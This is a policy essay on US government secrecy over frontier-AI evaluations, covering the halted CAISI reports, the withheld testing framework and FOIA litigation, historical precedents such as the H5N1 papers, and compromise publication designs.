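A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, which was to apply while agencies put the executive order into effect. Mahasenan's *White House Restricts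 Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026) reported the next day that the reason was national security.

According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had probably published far fewer. The Standing writes that CAISI had already published more than 40, which probably overstates what the public lost.

The agencies still published some assessments. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered another Chinese model, which its developer was about to offer for download. The agencies may have made these exceptions because attackers could learn little from a report on an open model that they could not find out for themselves. Officials may also have been happier to publish bad news about Chinese products than about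 American ones.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should have a role, but argued that open results help outside researchers. On 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary for the specific justification for blocking the reports, with a reply due by 1 September. Most of his letter was about findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing although the administration had told it to study that subject in the AI Action Plan. In November, AP reported that the centre was still not publishing its research and that the White House had not answered specific questions about it.

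### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It sued four agencies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

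The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September but declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the letter.

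| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a letter, or similar, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

### What the law lets officials withhold

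Anyone may request an agency's records under FOIA, which has nine exemptions. An agency may withhold a passage if any one of them applies, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify information only if its release could be expected to damage national security. They may not classify it to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The October letter predicted "grave damage", which is close to the standard for top secret. But Semafor reported that the administration had planned to brief AI companies on the framework in August, which is hard to reconcile with a top-secret document unless everyone attending had a clearance or the briefing left out the secret parts. Judges can inspect classified documents privately, but they usually defer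 to officials about what would harm national security.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share. A seven-page description of the government's own review process doesn't obviously fit either category.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and it matters most for what developers supply voluntarily. In *Critical Mass Energy Project*, a 1992 case, a federal appeals court let regulators withhold from campaigners safety reports that a nuclear industry group had provided voluntarily, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying them. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has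 promised to do the same. It left open whether the promise is essential. Logs that a developer gave CAISI under a voluntary agreement would therefore probably stay secret. A separate 2002 law protects information that companies volunteer to the government about the security of critical infrastructure.

Exemption 5 covers legal advice and officials' internal deliberations. It is a weak basis for withholding a finished policy, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that agencies may not use it to hide the rules they apply. Even if Protect Democracy won on this point, the government could still rely on Exemptions 1 and 3.

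FOIA is therefore a poor way to obtain an AI risk assessment. A law that explicitly required publication would be stronger, but it could also fail. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must by law put its annual reports online. In 2026 it moved them behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for new material but less convincing for reports that had been public for years, since adversaries could already have copied them.

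### Five arguments for secrecy

The most serious danger of publishing the assessments is that they could help attackers. In *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a Semafor columnist expects the reviews mainly to give the government a head start in offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. Peter Swire, an American law professor, argued in 2004 that secrecy protects a system best against a first attack, and that its value falls as attackers make more attempts and share what they learn. By that reasoning, officials have good grounds to protect details about an unreleased model for a while, but weaker grounds once the public can use it, because attackers can then try it thousands of times a day.

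Research on software flaws supports both sides. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time once a flaw became public. Arora had earlier found that attacks spiked after the release of a patch for a previously unknown flaw. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker first and the public later, often after 90 days. But little in an existential risk assessment would help attackers the way details of a software flaw do. A description of how testers defeated a model's safeguards might, but an estimate that the 30-year risk of extinction is between 0.1% and 20% would not.

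Developers also worry about trade secrets. A test score rarely reveals how a company trained its model, and CAISI's 2025 comparison of Chinese and American models reported failure rates without exposing anyone's code. Companies may be more afraid of a bad score, which is not a trade secret. Protecting the customer lists behind the "trusted partners" is a better reason for withholding information. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a partner, which would not identify any customers. Secrecy also affects competition. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework, so the largest companies learned more about the rules than their smaller rivals.

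Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test, which is why DualChem's developers kept its questions private. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but not the results. The Federal Reserve has long published large banks' results in its yearly stress tests while withholding many details of its models, partly so that banks could not tailor their portfolios to the models. In 2025, after banks had sued over the secrecy, it proposed to disclose the models too.

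Public thresholds similarly let companies design products that fall just below them. In October 2022, the United States announced performance limits for AI chips sold to China, and Nvidia soon designed a chip for that market that fell just below one of them. Officials closed the gap a year later. An AI developer might likewise build a model that scores just under the level that triggers a review, but keeping that level secret would prevent developers from planning for it.

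Companies may be less candid if officials publish what they share. The *Critical Mass* judges accepted this argument, and the aviation industry's confidential reports of near misses support it. Some evidence from AI companies weighs against it. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies kept working with the American centre. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to AP. However, the companies had cooperated with those publications, and the results did them little harm. Nobody knows how a developer would behave after losing a major contract because of a published finding.

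The last argument against publication is that a government warning about extinction would alarm people or markets. Sociologists who study disasters have found since the 1950s that mass panic after a warning is rare. More often, people ignore the warning or wait to see what their neighbours do. Three Mile Island appears to be an exception. In 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the damaged reactor to leave. That was about 3,500 people, but some 144,000 left the area. In a later survey, most of them gave confusing information as one of their reasons. Withholding an assessment would not prevent that kind of confusion if officials and researchers kept contradicting one another in public.

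The research does give reasons for restraint. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms. In a 2000 review of many experiments, Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that frightening messages worked best when they also gave people something effective to do. Otherwise, people tended to deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. An AI report gives ordinary readers very little to do, so it should at least explain what the government is doing.

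Investors have coped with worse news from the government than a wide range of probabilities. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress tests showing that 10 of the 19 largest American banks together needed another $75 billion. Some officials had feared a run on the weaker banks, but the results reassured investors, and most of the 10 banks raised the money privately. However, the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it. An AI report would have no comparable guarantee behind it, so the precedent is only partly reassuring.

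### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011, two research teams found that altered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus could pass between ferrets through the air. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health funded both teams. Wild H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. When the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them.

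The board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work, because it thought the possible harm from misuse was too great. The health department passed this recommendation to the journals in December 2011, but could only ask them to follow it. Under a policy dating from the Reagan administration, the government restricts federally funded basic research by classifying it, and officials had not classified these studies.

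Both journals said they would consider the cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. No such system existed, and to create one, officials would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries qualified and how to stop them from passing the details on. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, many of them flu researchers, who concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than partial publication.

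The American board met again in late March to consider revised papers. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and the findings could help health agencies notice dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence, which it granted in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

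No attack is known to have used either paper. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such attacks would be very rare anyway. Health agencies added the changes the papers identified to those they look for in wild viruses, although scientists disagree about how much this has helped.

The dispute shows why a system for sharing sensitive details must exist before anyone needs it. The board first chose a compromise, which failed largely because nobody could carry it out. The flu researchers wanted to publish, so officials had to act to delay them, whereas an AI assessment written by a government agency stays secret unless officials act to release it. A law on AI assessments should therefore make publication the default and require a reason for each omission.

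### Arguments for publication

Outsiders can correct a published assessment. Readers can notice the mismatched references behind the 2024 AI chapter's 30-year judgement only because the chapter is public. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation is meant to provide a second opinion on a company's claims, and that nobody can rely on that opinion without knowing who the evaluators are or what they assumed. It accepts secrecy for specific details that could help hackers.

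An AI report would need to include its data and formulas as well as its conclusions, wherever these are safe to release, so that others can check the work. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Politicians cited the finding for three years before a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained the original spreadsheet and found errors and disputed choices in it. The corrected figure was growth of 2.2%.

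Publication also makes it harder for officials to do nothing about a warning. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush received an intelligence briefing with the headline "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The public first read it in April 2004, too late to press him to act before the September 11 attacks. But the Hart–Rudman commission's public warning earlier in 2001 achieved little before the attacks either. Publicity lets voters and legislators demand a response, but they may not do so.

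Officials should also have to account for what they do. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and a two-week restricted release of an OpenAI model. There were no published criteria at the time, so the companies' customers and competitors could not judge whether officials had treated the two developers alike.

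Another argument for publication is based on consent. People who would die in an AI catastrophe have a claim to know how likely their government thinks it is. Nobody can individually opt out of the risk, so voting is the practical form of consent. Americans chose a new Congress in November 2026 while the main federal testing centre was publishing none of its research. The argument is convincing for publishing the overall estimate and the reasons behind it, but it doesn't require releasing test questions, which no voter needs.

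States and allies could also use the findings. California's emergency office collects reports from developers but does not test models. Josh Becker, a California state senator, supplied a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's case. The federal government can share secrets with foreign intelligence services and with state officials who have clearances, but those officials would still struggle to justify a new law or budget using evidence they could not show their legislatures. Britain's AISI has published many of its results, so when the US keeps its findings secret, the public learns more about some American models from the British government than from the American one.

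### Whether secrecy protects honest findings

A scientist might write more frankly in a secret report, because no journalist will quote it and no company will complain. The Federal Reserve's interest rate committee provides unusually good evidence on this. In 1993, its members learned that verbatim records of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then voiced less disagreement in meetings. Stephen Hansen and two colleagues confirmed in 2018 that members conformed more, but also found that the less experienced ones came better prepared. They judged that publishing the records probably did more good than harm. An AI panel could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and publicity by keeping its discussions private and publishing its conclusions, data and signed dissents.

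The greater threat to a federal assessment is pressure from the President, who would see the report whether or not it was public. The government released the National Intelligence Council's memo on Venezuela in response to a FOIA request shortly before Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head in May 2025. Publication did not protect him, but she could have dismissed him even if the memo had stayed secret, and then few people would have known what he had concluded.

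President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. The figures were already public, and economists could check later ones against private payroll data for signs of tampering. The bureau releases its main figures on dates announced well in advance, and only a few officials outside it see them early. The same rules would make it much harder for the White House to edit an AI assessment for political reasons, because it would have little time to demand changes and an unexplained delay would be obvious.

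### Compromises

Five designs fall between full secrecy and full publication.

| Design | Objection it meets | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public text with a classified annex | Help to attackers | The public text may be misleading, and few legislators may read the annex |
| Delayed release | Attackers could exploit flaws before anyone fixes them | Evidence goes out of date, and officials may extend the delay |
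| Aggregated data | Trade secrets and companies' candour | Readers cannot identify a careless company |
| Public thresholds with secret tests | Tests spoiled by exposure | Companies may aim just below the threshold |
| Independent review of redactions | Officials hiding embarrassing findings | Reviewers need clearances, and the President may overrule them |

The classified annex is the most familiar of these, and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons shows how it can go wrong. The secret version, about 90 pages long, recorded dissents from analysts at the State and Energy Departments. The public version left out much of the doubt, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgements. The Washington Post reported that no more than six senators read past the secret version's summary, so it did little to correct the impression in Congress.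 An AI law should require the public text to state the same likelihoods, confidence levels and dissents as the classified one, so that the annex contains only supporting details.

Delaying publication works well for a specific flaw but not for a whole report. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time continued, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about 7,000-fold over a five-year delay like the Federal Reserve's, and the report would be badly out of date when it appeared. The law should require agencies to withhold particular details for a fixed period and publish the rest immediately.

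Aggregate figures can reveal an individual company's data when only a few companies report. If five developers report 40 incidents in total, and four of them have separately disclosed a combined 30, anyone can work out that the fifth had 10. Statistical agencies often suppress a total when too few firms contribute to it or one firm dominates it. That rule might leave very little to publish about frontier AI. It would be simpler for Congress to make serious incidents public under the company's name and keep only technical details confidential.

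De Mooy's proposal for public thresholds follows the export rules, in which limits such as the length of encryption keys have long been public while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The NSA could keep its hacking tests classified and still publish the abilities that trigger a review. Publishing them would have answered most of the complaints about the August framework, though the public still would not learn how any model had performed.

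Independent review matters most when officials want to hide a finding because it is unwelcome. In 1992, Congress created a board of five outside citizens to decide whether agencies could withhold records about President Kennedy's assassination. Agencies could appeal its decisions only to the President. The board ruled on thousands of documents and released most of what the agencies had blacked out. But those records were about 30 years old, and a board for AI would have to judge current secrets within weeks. It would also need technical staff, or it would tend to accept what the agencies told it.

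A President could still overrule such a board and keep a whole assessment secret. Under rules dating from the 1970s, either chamber of Congress could then vote to release classified information held by its intelligence committee, even if the President objects. Neither chamber is known to have done so over a President's objection, and the rules apply only to information the committee already has. A reporting law should therefore require the agencies to send the complete assessment, including its annex, to both intelligence committees on the day they send it to the White House.
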